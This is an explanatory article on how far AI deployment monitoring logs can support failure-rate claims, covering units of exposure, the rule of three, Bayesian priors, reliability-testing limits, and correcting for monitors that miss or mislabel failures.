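# How much evidence deployment monitoring logs provide about AI reliability

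## What a monitoring log records and what a failure-rate claim says

A monitoring log is the record an operator keeps of an AI system while people use it. Operators use their logs to find and repair faults, and they also cite them as evidence of reliability, as OpenAI did in 2026 with a record of its internal coding agents. The usual argument is that a clean or nearly clean log shows that serious failures are rare.

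Reliability engineers weighed this kind of argument long before modern AI, when software took over critical tasks in aircraft and industrial plants. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that no method then available could demonstrate the very low failure rates the most critical systems needed. A popular AI service has an advantage over those systems because it can accumulate millions of uses in a few months. But AI services change more often, and whether an answer counts as a failure is often a matter of judgement.

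If a service has run for five months with no serious failure on record, its operator can report that. Whether the operator can also claim a failure rate below, say, one in a million depends on what the log counts, how reviewers judged the entries, how much the entries repeat one another, and whether the system has changed since the entries were logged.

### What a log holds

Many AI logs consist of traces. A trace follows one request through the software, and each timed step within it, such as a call to a model or a search tool, is a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is a published format for recording a single call to a model. Every such span must include the kind of operation and the model's provider. It also includes a conversation identifier and the name of the requested model when they are available, and an error type when the call ended in an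 error. The name of the model that answered is recommended. Message text and the operator's instructions to the model are opt-in, with a warning that they may contain sensitive information.

The error field in such an entry covers events like timeouts and server faults, so a fluent but wrong answer that arrives on time leaves it empty. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) makes the same point about the web's standard success code, which is no evidence that the answer was correct. The entry also has no field for the user's account or the safeguards in force, so an operator who wants those in the log has to add them.

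Judgements about quality are made separately. Typically an automated monitor scans the sessions and raises alerts, and human reviewers confirm or dismiss some of them. OpenTelemetry also has fields for these judgements, which hold the name of the evaluation, a label for the score and a free-text explanation.

Operators often keep or review only a sample, and the sampling rule affects how often failures appear in it. OpenTelemetry's format marks a few fields as useful for deciding which calls to keep, including the operation, the requested model and the server address, and says they should be provided at the start of the call. None of these fields describes how the call ended, so a random sample drawn at that moment does not favour failures or successes. A sample of sessions that raised an alert will normally contain a far higher share of failures than ordinary use does.

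Logs are more scattered for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. In the system that *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes, each agent writes its own log, and an engineer has to join several logs to follow one request. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) ask for a record that links each task to the system's configuration, the tools it used, the permissions it checked, any human intervention, the effects on the outside world and the severity of any failure.

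From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, *Article 12* of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. For certain biometric systems, the log must include at least the start and end of each use and the input that led to a match, but the Act does not require it to record whether the match was correct. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft in June 2026 but was not yet complete.

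### Sessions, failures and exposure

Calculating a failure rate from a log requires fixed definitions. A session is one unit of use, such as a conversation or an agent's task, that either fails or does not. A failure is a session whose outcome breaks a rule written before anyone looked at the data. Even an honest analyst who writes the rule afterwards can shape it to exclude awkward cases. People can still disagree about how to apply a rule fixed in advance. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether the model's replies were desirable agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time.

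Exposure is the amount of use the log covers, in sessions, hours or miles. The failure rate is the probability that a session fails or, for a system that runs continuously, the number of failures per hour or mile. If *k* of *n* sessions fail, the natural estimate of the rate is *k*/*n*. The rate can't be estimated without *n*, and Pan and colleagues list unrecorded exposure among the main obstacles to measuring AI reliability.

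Software failures can be assigned a probability even though software in principle does the same thing each time it receives the same input in the same state. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, explain that the uncertainty arises in use, because nobody knows where the remaining faults are or can predict which inputs will arrive and expose them. Generative models add another source of chance, because the same request can produce different outputs.

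A failure rate depends on both the system and how it is used. The operational profile is the mix of inputs and conditions that a system meets. For example, a coding assistant may fail rarely on short scripts but often on old banking software. A release is one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools and safeguards. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence should come from the exact configuration in use, and that changing a prompt or a tool can invalidate earlier results.

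The sample log, an invented record that illustrates these terms, covers 10 million sessions over 150 days, from 20,000 accounts with 500 sessions each. The operator ran five successive releases in that time, each handling 2 million sessions. Reviewers confirmed 500 moderate failures, which caused harm that staff could fix, and no critical failures, which would have caused serious and lasting harm. The raw rate of moderate failures is 500 / 10,000,000, or 1 in 20,000 sessions.

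### How the unit changes the number

The same 500 failures give very different rates in other units. Suppose each session has ten messages, each failure is one bad message, every account was active every day, and no account had more than one failure.

| Unit | Exposure | Units with a failure | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Message | 100,000,000 | 500 | 1 in 200,000 |
| Session | 10,000,000 | 500 | 1 in 20,000 |
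| Account-day | 3,000,000 | 500 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Account | 20,000 | 500 | 1 in 40 |

All four figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the last depends heavily on how the failures are spread across accounts. If 50 accounts had ten failures each, the rate per session would stay at 1 in 20,000, but the rate per account would fall to 1 in 400.

Published figures also depend on whether they count users or messages. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.07% of users active in a given week but only 0.01% of messages, and that heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT appeared in 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. A reader who saw only the message figures would think the problem was five to seven times smaller. These figures measure signs of distress among users rather than model failures, but the choice of unit affects failure rates in the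 same way. The estimates for suicidal thinking, 0.15% of users and 0.05% of messages, also differ in definition, because the user figure covers only explicit indicators while the message figure also includes implicit ones.

The best unit for a failure rate matches how harm arises. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a rate per flight for flight-control software, because the danger is concentrated at take-off and landing, and an hour of cruising provides little evidence about either. There is a similar reason to measure chatbot failures per conversation rather than per message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a rate per message averages over messages with quite different risks. OpenAI has also written that signs of risk can be spread across messages that each seem ordinary on their own, and a reviewer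 who reads one message at a time may miss them. The unit for agents remains unsettled. *Towards an Agent Operating System* calls the unit of observation undefined, since a single model call is too small and a full run of the task is expensive to examine.

Logging products also organize their records differently, which makes comparisons harder. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), Amazon's tool for agents arranges records as sessions, traces and spans, while LangSmith groups runs into traces and links the traces of one conversation with a thread identifier. An assessor who compares two services has to check that a "session" means the same thing in both.

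### Upper bounds and confidence

If a log contains no failures, the estimated failure rate is zero, which is hard to take literally. Assessors usually report an upper bound instead, which is the highest failure rate that the data do not rule out at a stated confidence, conventionally 95%. "Confidence" has two meanings here, and they support different claims.

In the frequentist sense, 95% confidence describes how often the method for computing a bound errs. Suppose ten independent sessions all go well. If the true failure rate were 26%, ten successes would have probability 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. Any higher rate would make them less likely, so 26% is the 95% upper bound. An assessor who applies this method to many systems will state a bound below the true rate at most 5% of the time. The method does not give the probability that this particular system's rate is below 26%.

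In the Bayesian sense, confidence is a degree of belief, and the assessor must start with one. An assessor might think the failure rate is either 1% or 20%, with both equally likely. Ten clean sessions have probability 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904 under the lower rate and 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 under the higher. The assessor's belief in the lower rate should therefore rise from 50% to 0.904 / (0.904 + 0.107), or about 89%. A colleague who started with 10% belief in the lower rate would end at about 48% after the same ten sessions.

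The Bayesian answer addresses the question most people have in mind, but it requires a starting belief that somebody has to defend. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) accept this requirement in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They argue that claims about safety and reliability can rarely be certain, and that expert judgement will continue to play a part in them.

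### Independence and stationarity

The calculations above treat sessions like tosses of one coin. They assume that sessions are independent, meaning that once the failure rate is known, the outcome of one session gives no information about the outcome of another. This condition is needed because tosses of an unfamiliar coin do inform each other in a weaker sense, since a long run of heads suggests a biased coin and so more heads to come. If a clerk tosses a coin once and writes the result down a hundred times, the entries are not independent even when the coin's bias is known, and together they provide only as much evidence as one toss.

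A process is stationary if its statistical behaviour does not change over time. If someone swaps one coin for another halfway through a series of tosses, the tosses may still be independent, but the overall share of heads may not match either coin's probability of heads.

Real logs depart from both ideals. Failures come in bursts with a single cause, such as a bad server, a faulty update or one user's repeated request. If a faulty update caused 400 of the sample log's 500 moderate failures in one afternoon, the log would contain about a hundred separate failure events, perhaps fewer. Successes also repeat. An account that asks for the same sales summary every morning adds 150 clean sessions to the log but very little information about how the system handles other requests. Agents that keep a memory between tasks can carry a fault from one session into later ones.

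The actual failure rate shifts when the operator ships a new release, when new kinds of users arrive, or when a tool or document collection the system relies on changes. The measured rate can also shift while the actual rate stays the same. OpenAI warned that its figures on sensitive conversations may not be comparable with later ones because its definitions and detection tools were still developing.

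### History, present rate and forecast

Three statements about the sample log sound alike but need different support. The first, "Reviewers confirmed no critical failure in 10 million sessions," reports a past result. It involves no probability, and an auditor can check it against the log. It does not cover failures the monitor missed.

"The critical-failure rate is below 3 in 10 million" is a claim about a probability, which nobody can observe directly. The figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of clean sessions. The rule assumes that sessions are independent, that the monitor misses no critical failures and that the system did not change. None of these conditions is certain to hold for the sample log. If "the rate" means the rate of the system now in service, only the fifth release's 2 million sessions are direct evidence of it.

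"There will be no critical failure in the next five months" is a forecast that depends on how many sessions are run in that time as well as on the failure rate. Even if all the operator's assumptions hold and the bound is correct, the true rate could be as high as the bound of 3 in 10 million. At that rate, another 10 million sessions would produce at least one critical failure with probability 1 − e⁻³, or about 95%.

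Civil aviation shows how low a failure rate must be before a forecast is reassuring. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for critical avionics. At that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have a probability of about 0.1 of at least one such failure. They add that predictions succeed only if future failures arise in much the same way as the observed ones. An operator breaks that condition by releasing a new version or adding a new group of customers.

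### How well operators can measure these things today

The broadest account of current practice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the evidence came from three workshops in the spring of 2025, with more than 250 participants from government, industry and research, and from a review of 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. They arrived at six categories of monitoring:

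- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether its infrastructure gives consistent service
- human factors: the quality and transparency of its dealings with people
- security: its exposure to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it follows laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts: its wider effects on human flourishing

A failure rate can belong to any of the first five, depending on how failure is defined. The obstacles that participants and papers described affect nearly every number used to calculate it. Reliable labels for correct outputs are often late, expensive or missing, which makes the number of failures uncertain. Systems spread over many machines produce fragmented logs, which makes the number of sessions uncertain too. Practitioners struggle to detect drift, the gradual change in inputs or performance that undermines stationarity, and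 some asked whether anyone had set a baseline to measure it against. Human reviewers cannot keep up with growing traffic, and how to combine their verdicts with those of automated judges is an open question. One participant called recording uncertainty in monitoring results "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored."

Rao and colleagues collected views from workshop participants, several of whom were invited, and did not audit any company's logs. Their findings are good evidence that these problems exist but weak evidence of how common they are. Monitoring has no agreed standards, a point stressed both by the participants and in the literature, so it is unwise to assume that two operators' failure rates mean the same thing.

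Researchers can use public incident databases to learn how AI systems fail, but not to calculate how often, because the databases seldom record how much the systems were used. Participants also complained that the selection of incidents depends on news coverage.

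## How much failure-free use a claim needs when conditions are ideal

The rule of three assumes independent sessions, a perfect monitor and an unchanging release. No real log meets all three conditions, but the ideal case is worth working out first because it gives the assessor a bound to correct for the conditions the log doesn't meet. Most of these corrections weaken the claim.

### The rule of three

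Suppose each session fails with probability *p*. One session goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent sessions all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*. At 99% confidence, the right-hand side is ln 0.01, or about −4.6, so the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

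For critical failures in the sample log, the higher confidence level raises the bound from 3 in 10 million to 4.6 in 10 million. Keeping the bound at 3 in 10 million would take about 50% more sessions.

Surgeons face the same problem when a new operation has gone well so far. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons use the rule for series of more than 30 patients. The approximation is loose in shorter series, and for ten clean cases it gives 30% instead of the exact 26% found earlier. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule appeared in the medical literature by 1975, and regulators now tell drug companies in guidance to use it when assigning a frequency to a side effect discovered only after the drug went on sale.

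The rule also works for subgroups, but the bounds are weaker. If 10,000 of the sample log's sessions dealt with doses of medicine, the bound for those sessions is 3 in 10,000, a thousand times higher than the bound for the whole log.

An upper bound makes a poor estimate, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing the two can produce incoherent comparisons. Suppose one release has no failures in 1,000 sessions and another has two. The rule of three gives the first release a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, while the ordinary estimate for the second is 2 in 1,000, so the release with the worse record looks safer. Adding several bounds together also exaggerates the risk. If an operator tracks ten kinds of critical failure and has seen none in 10 million sessions, the ten separate bounds add up to 30 in 10 million, but the bound for all critical failures together is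 still 3 in 10 million.

### After one or two failures

If the record contains failures, the assessor finds the failure rate *p* at which the probability of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. When *p* is small and *n* is large, the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean *m* = *np*. The probability of at most one failure is then e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m*), which falls to 0.05 when *m* is 4.74. For at most two failures, it is e⁻ᵐ(1 + *m* + *m*²/2), which reaches 0.05 when *m* is 6.30. Dividing *m* by *n* gives the bound on *p*.

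| Critical failures in 10 million sessions | 95% bound, per 10 million | 99% bound, per 10 million | Total sessions needed for a 95% bound of 3 in 10 million |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 10.0 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.6 | 15.8 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.4 | 21.0 million |

After one failure, the operator therefore needs another 5.8 million failure-free sessions to support the original claim. The sample log could contain four critical failures and still support the weaker claim that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, at 95% confidence.

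The operator should fix the length of the record in advance. Suppose an operator plans to stop at 10 million sessions if none has failed, and otherwise to continue to 15.8 million and accept one failure in total. If the true failure rate is exactly 3 in 10 million, this plan produces a favourable result 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, because it has two chances to do so.

When a log contains many failures, the upper bound is close to the observed rate. For the sample log's 500 moderate failures, the same method gives an upper bound of about 538 in 10 million, 8% above the observed rate. Chance variation is a small part of the uncertainty in this case, as long as the failures are independent.

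### The exposure that safety standards imply

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) applies this arithmetic to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. It sets one scale for functions that act on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, and another for functions that run continuously.

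| Level | Failure probability per demand, below | Clean demands, 95% / 99% | Failures per hour, below | Clean hours, 95% / 99% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 / 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 / 460,000 |
| 2 | 10⁻² | 300 / 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million / 4.6 million |
| 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 / 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million / 46 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 / 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million / 460 million |

These are targets for whole safety functions, hardware included. As Ladkin points out, the standard sets no such numbers for software alone.

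The sample log's 10 million clean sessions are more than 200 times the 46,000 demands in the bottom row, but they would not qualify the service for level 4, because the standard requires more than a good operating record. The exposure figures also hold only if past and future inputs have the same distribution, the software starts each run from a defined state, and someone detects every failure, including any that another failure hides. An AI agent that carries memory from one task to the next might not meet the second condition.

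Ladkin gives two examples of how easily a hidden difference can invalidate the calculation. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. If that combination never occurred in the old records but occasionally occurs in a new application, the software will fail there despite its failure-free record. In the other example, developers had assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS signals, but it stopped working properly soon after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

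### Butler and Finelli's limit

Civil aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is ten times stricter than the lowest row of the table. By the rule of three, demonstrating it with 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on a single computer. In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used similar arithmetic in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* to argue that testing cannot establish such rates.

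Butler and Finelli's own example was stricter still, with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. A tester running one copy of such a system would wait an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail. Running 10,000 copies would cut the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models. Testers run a program until it fails, fix the fault, run it again and extrapolate the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six programs. In one of them, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to less than 0.001 after the sixth, and the logarithms of the rates lay close to a straight line. They extended the line to 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, the rate that the flight requirement implied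 for a system taking ten inputs a second. The program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures assume that the line stays straight far beyond the data.

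Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (2000) reported the same diminishing returns in every data set analysed by the Centre for Software Reliability in London. In one command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found early, so the remaining ones are harder to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. For safety-critical software, Littlewood's cautious alternative is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free use since the last fix.

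Redundancy is another possible way to support a claim of a very low failure rate. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system acts on the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions will fail together on only about 3 inputs in 10¹². At one input a second, that is about 10⁻⁸ system failures per hour, a rate too low for any feasible test of the whole system to confirm.

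The weak point is the assumption that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculated that without it, the failure probability in the same example could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100 per hour. An engineer would have to measure how often versions fail together, and measuring such rare events takes as long as testing the whole system. If versions fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a 100-year test would probably produce no joint failures, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

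Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions failed independently. Littlewood explains that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and that some inputs are difficult for everyone, so a failure by one version makes a failure by another more likely. The same problem arises when an AI service uses a second model to check the first one's answers. A request that misleads one model may well mislead the other, so the operator cannot simply multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will fail.

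Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the average testing time before a failure at their target rate falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. At one input a month, it falls to 16 days. They added that such systems are seldom real-time systems, the subject of their paper.

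### From a clean past to the next period

Littlewood and Strigini reached a related limit in 1993 by asking how long a system that has not yet failed is likely to keep running without failure. Their argument is Bayesian and starts from a flat prior, under which all failure rates are equally plausible before any evidence.

Let λ be the unknown number of failures per hour. A system with rate λ runs for *T* hours without failure with probability e^(−λT). Multiplying the flat prior by this probability, and scaling the result so that it adds up to 1, gives the assessor's updated belief about λ, which has density *T*e^(−λT). For any particular λ, the chance of surviving another *t* hours is e^(−λt). The assessor averages that chance over the updated belief:

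P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λt) · *T*e^(−λT) dλ = *T*/(*T* + *t*)

When *t* equals *T*, the answer is one half. After a thousand clean hours, the assessor can give only even odds on another thousand.

The same formula works for sessions. The sample log's 150 days without a critical failure give a 50% chance of another 150 days without one at the same level of use. The chance of a full year without one is 150/515, or 29%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that there will be no critical failure can predict only about eight days ahead, which is one nineteenth of the 150 days.

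With a flat prior, the updated belief also puts 95% probability on rates below 3/*T*, so the rule of three has a Bayesian reading as well as a frequentist one. Ladkin describes 95% confidence as a better than 19-in-20 chance that the claim is true, and an assessor who accepts the flat prior can justifiably say this.

Many assessors would not accept a uniform prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that different priors, all meant to express ignorance, can lead to conflicting conclusions when no events have occurred. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, puts more weight on low failure rates. Using it raises the estimated chance of a second failure-free period from 50% to 71% and lowers the 95% bound on the failure rate from 3/*T* to 1.9/*T*. The two priors would give nearly the same answer if the log contained hundreds of failures.

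The paper recommends that assessors use what they know about the system, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If earlier evidence is worth another 10 million clean sessions, the chance of a clean period after the sample log rises from one half to two thirds. But to reach 95%, the earlier evidence would have to be worth 180 million clean sessions, eighteen times the log itself. The claim would then rest mostly on that evidence, and an outsider would want to examine it more closely than the log. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids choosing a single prior by computing the lowest confidence allowed by any prior the assessor can justify.

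### Whether a large user base removes the limit

Butler and Finelli considered expensive flight computers that a laboratory might test ten at a time. A popular AI service can handle 10 million sessions a day, all on the same release. At that pace, it would take 300 days to log the 3 billion failure-free sessions needed to support a claim that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per session. The old limit therefore seems no longer to apply to AI.

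This is largely correct for a bound on the rate per session. Suppose a large service runs for 150 days at 10 million sessions a day and has no critical failure. Its 1.5 billion failure-free sessions give an upper bound of 2 in a billion, which is 1/150 of the sample log's bound. A person who has 500 sessions with the large service therefore faces a risk of at most about 1 in a million, compared with 1.5 in 10,000 for the same number of sessions with the service in the sample log.

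If a service has had *n* clean sessions and expects another *n*, the bound on the expected number of critical failures is *n* × 3/*n*, or 3, whatever the value of *n*. Neither operator can therefore rule out an average of three critical failures over the next 150 days, and under a flat prior both have a 50% chance of at least one. If use of either service doubles, the bound rises to six and the chance of at least one failure rises to two thirds. Estimates of how far driverless cars must travel to demonstrate their safety use the same arithmetic, with miles in place of sessions.

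An operator or regulator who worries about total harm therefore needs a clean record that is long compared with the future use it is meant to cover, and scale alone does not help. To keep expected failures below 0.1, past use must be at least 30 times future use. A hospital that plans only 10,000 sessions on the release in the sample log would easily meet this requirement, with at most 0.003 expected failures, if its sessions resembled those in the log.

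The evidence also comes late, because people have to use the system while the operator collects it. If the true rate were 3 in 10 million, the first 10 million sessions would include three critical failures on average. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) makes a similar point about aircraft. Some flight software had run without failure for years in hundreds of planes, which showed that very high reliability was possible, but regulators had to decide whether to let the planes fly before that record existed.

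### The case for modest targets

Measurement is still useful when the target is less extreme. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that even a rough figure can improve decisions about safety. He described a system that fails if a software component and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails on its own. The backup has a failure rate of 10⁻² and the third part a rate of 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give the software an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third part look like the only one worth improving. If the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software, and the two failures are independent, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴. That is ten times the rate of the third part, so engineers should improve the software or its backup first. An estimate of the software's reliability to within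 a factor of ten is enough to show this.

Ashmore also showed that large numbers of tests can be run quickly. By the 99% rule, a claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per test needs about 4.6 million failure-free tests. An automated set-up for a control algorithm already in service ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, so a 32-core machine would finish in under eight minutes. Ashmore conceded that software operating in real time is much harder to assess. A claim of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour would need about 4.6 million failure-free hours, which Ashmore described as "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

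The primary protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency, runs on about 100,000 lines of code. Its original target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. Littlewood recounts that the experts judged the evidence from the development process, testing and code analysis strong enough for only 10⁻³. They then re-examined the safety case for the whole plant and found that this more modest target was sufficient.

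The weaker figure was tolerable because there was also a simpler secondary system, which used hard-wired circuits instead of software. Its target was 10⁻⁴, which gave a combined target of 10⁻⁷. Multiplying the two figures is easier to defend here than for two computer programs, because the designs have so little in common. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, still treats the independence of two complex computer-based systems as an open question. It also gives 10⁻⁴ per demand as the best claim anyone can currently justify for a single such system.

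Testing time helps explain why the limit is at that level. Each test of the Sizewell primary system took about five minutes, according to Littlewood and colleagues. At 99% confidence, a claim of 10⁻³ needs 4,600 failure-free tests, or 16 days on one test rig running continuously. A claim of 10⁻⁴ needs 46,000 tests and 160 days, and Littlewood reports that engineers carried out a test of that size. A claim of 10⁻⁵ would take more than four years. Faster methods may move the limit. The University of Bristol's *New statistical testing methods enhance confidence in software for safe nuclear energy* describes a model that estimates reliability from software running on simulated hardware, which could allow a very large number of tests at once.

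In the ideal case, the sample log is long enough to support a critical-failure rate below 1 in a million with 99% confidence, which takes 4.6 million clean sessions. It is too short to support a rate below 1 in 10 million, which would take 30 million clean sessions even at 95% confidence. The 1-in-a-million claim would be useful to many buyers, but it depends on knowing that every one of those sessions was clean. Ashmore's tests had a formal specification, so a program could check each result automatically. An AI operator usually has no such specification for answers written in ordinary language and relies instead on a monitor that can miss failures.

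## Correcting for failures the monitor misses or mislabels

A monitor's sensitivity is the share of failures it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of good sessions it flags. An assessor who knows both rates can estimate the number of failures from the number of alerts.

### From alerts to failures

Let θ be the true failure rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. A session can raise an alert because it failed and the monitor caught it, which has probability *s*θ, or because it went well and the monitor flagged it anyway, which has probability *f*(1 − θ). The share of sessions that raise an alert is therefore

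*a* = *s*θ + *f*(1 − θ)

and solving for the failure rate gives

θ = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that grade other models' answers.

Suppose the sample log's monitor catches 60% of moderate failures and wrongly flags 1 good session in 10,000. Over 10 million sessions, it raises about 1,000 false alerts on top of the 500 real ones. The alert rate is then 1.5 in 10,000, and the formula gives a failure rate of 0.83 in 10,000, or 833 failures. This estimate depends heavily on the false-positive rate. The same 1,500 alerts would imply only 500 failures if that rate were 1.2 in 10,000, and 1,167 if it were 0.8 in 10,000. Measuring such a low false-positive rate to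 within about 10% would require labelling roughly a million good sessions.

Human review takes much less work, because reviewers only have to read the 1,500 alerts. If they judge every alert correctly, they remove the false ones, and dividing the confirmed count by the monitor's 60% sensitivity gives the corrected estimate. The 500 confirmed failures again imply about 833 real ones, of which the monitor missed 333. The estimated failure rate rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 12,000. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the sensitivity has to be the share of real failures that the monitor flags and reviewers then confirm. If reviewers wrongly dismiss one in ten of the real failures they read, that share falls to 54% and the estimate rises to 926 failures.

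False alerts distort an unreviewed count more when failures are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest has run daily for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its rules. If 0.1% of views involve a violation and the labelling model's false-positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of the apparent violations are false. Missing a tenth of the real violations lowers the count by only a tenth. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest applies the correction once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the sample log's raw alerts, the false-positive rate is two thirds of the measured rate.

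### When the monitor has caught nothing

A clean record bounds only the rate of failures that the monitor would have caught. The rule of three puts the rate of these failures, *s*θ, below 3/*n*, so the overall failure rate, θ, is below 3/(*sn*). At 60% sensitivity, the sample log's bound on critical failures rises from 3 in 10 million to 5 in 10 million.

That figure treats the sensitivity as known. If the sensitivity is instead estimated from a trial in which the monitor caught 60 of 100 known failures, the assessor can keep the overall confidence at 95% by calculating two bounds at 97.5% confidence each. The upper bound on catchable failures is 3.7 in 10 million, and the lower bound on sensitivity is about 50%. Dividing the first by the second gives 7.4 in 10 million. If the trial had used only ten failures and the monitor had caught six, the result would be 14 in 10 million.

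The monitor's 60% catch rate is for moderate failures. The log contains no confirmed critical failures, so the operator can't use it to estimate what share of them the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 10% of critical failures, the upper bound on their rate is 30 in 10 million, and if it catches none, the log doesn't provide an upper bound.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a check close to this last case in *Catching One in Five*. Their company runs an agent that takes food and drink orders, and an automated check passes or fails each conversation. In a batch of 100 test conversations, the check failed none, but human review confirmed 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a check fails no conversations, nobody can bound the true defect rate without independent human data. A known minimum sensitivity would give a bound, but their data could not establish such a minimum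 because the check caught none of the 23 defects.

The cause was partly organisational. The language model that graded 220 conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of them, but none of these notes became a recorded failure because the pass-or-fail check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. An operator should therefore measure sensitivity on the entries that reach the log, since a model that notices a problem may have no way to record it as a failure. The evidence comes from one ordering agent and from generated conversations that deliberately included many difficult cases, so the exact figures will not carry over to other services.

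### Estimating sensitivity

Missed failures look like successes in the log, so estimating the monitor's sensitivity takes extra work. The easiest method is to give the monitor sessions with planted failures and count how many it flags. This assumes that planted failures are as hard to catch as real ones, but they are often easier. People plant failures they can imagine and tend to choose clear-cut ones so that nobody disputes the label. The monitor's developers may also have used the same list of known problems when they built it.

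The ordering agent's grader did best on errors visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on errors visible only by comparing several turns, such as losing track of which order the customer was confirming. If a monitor caught 90% of the single-reply errors and 30% of the others, and the two were equally common, its real sensitivity would be 60%. A trial using only single-reply errors would give 90%, and the operator of the sample log would then estimate 556 moderate failures instead of 833.

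#### Auditing unflagged sessions

A random audit of unflagged sessions avoids the problem of artificial examples, but it assumes that the sample is truly random and that the auditors recognize a failure when they read one. The obstacle is the time it takes. The 333 missed failures are spread among nearly 10 million unflagged sessions, or about 1 in 30,000, so auditors must read about 90,000 sessions for a 95% chance of finding even one. At five minutes a session, that takes 7,500 hours.

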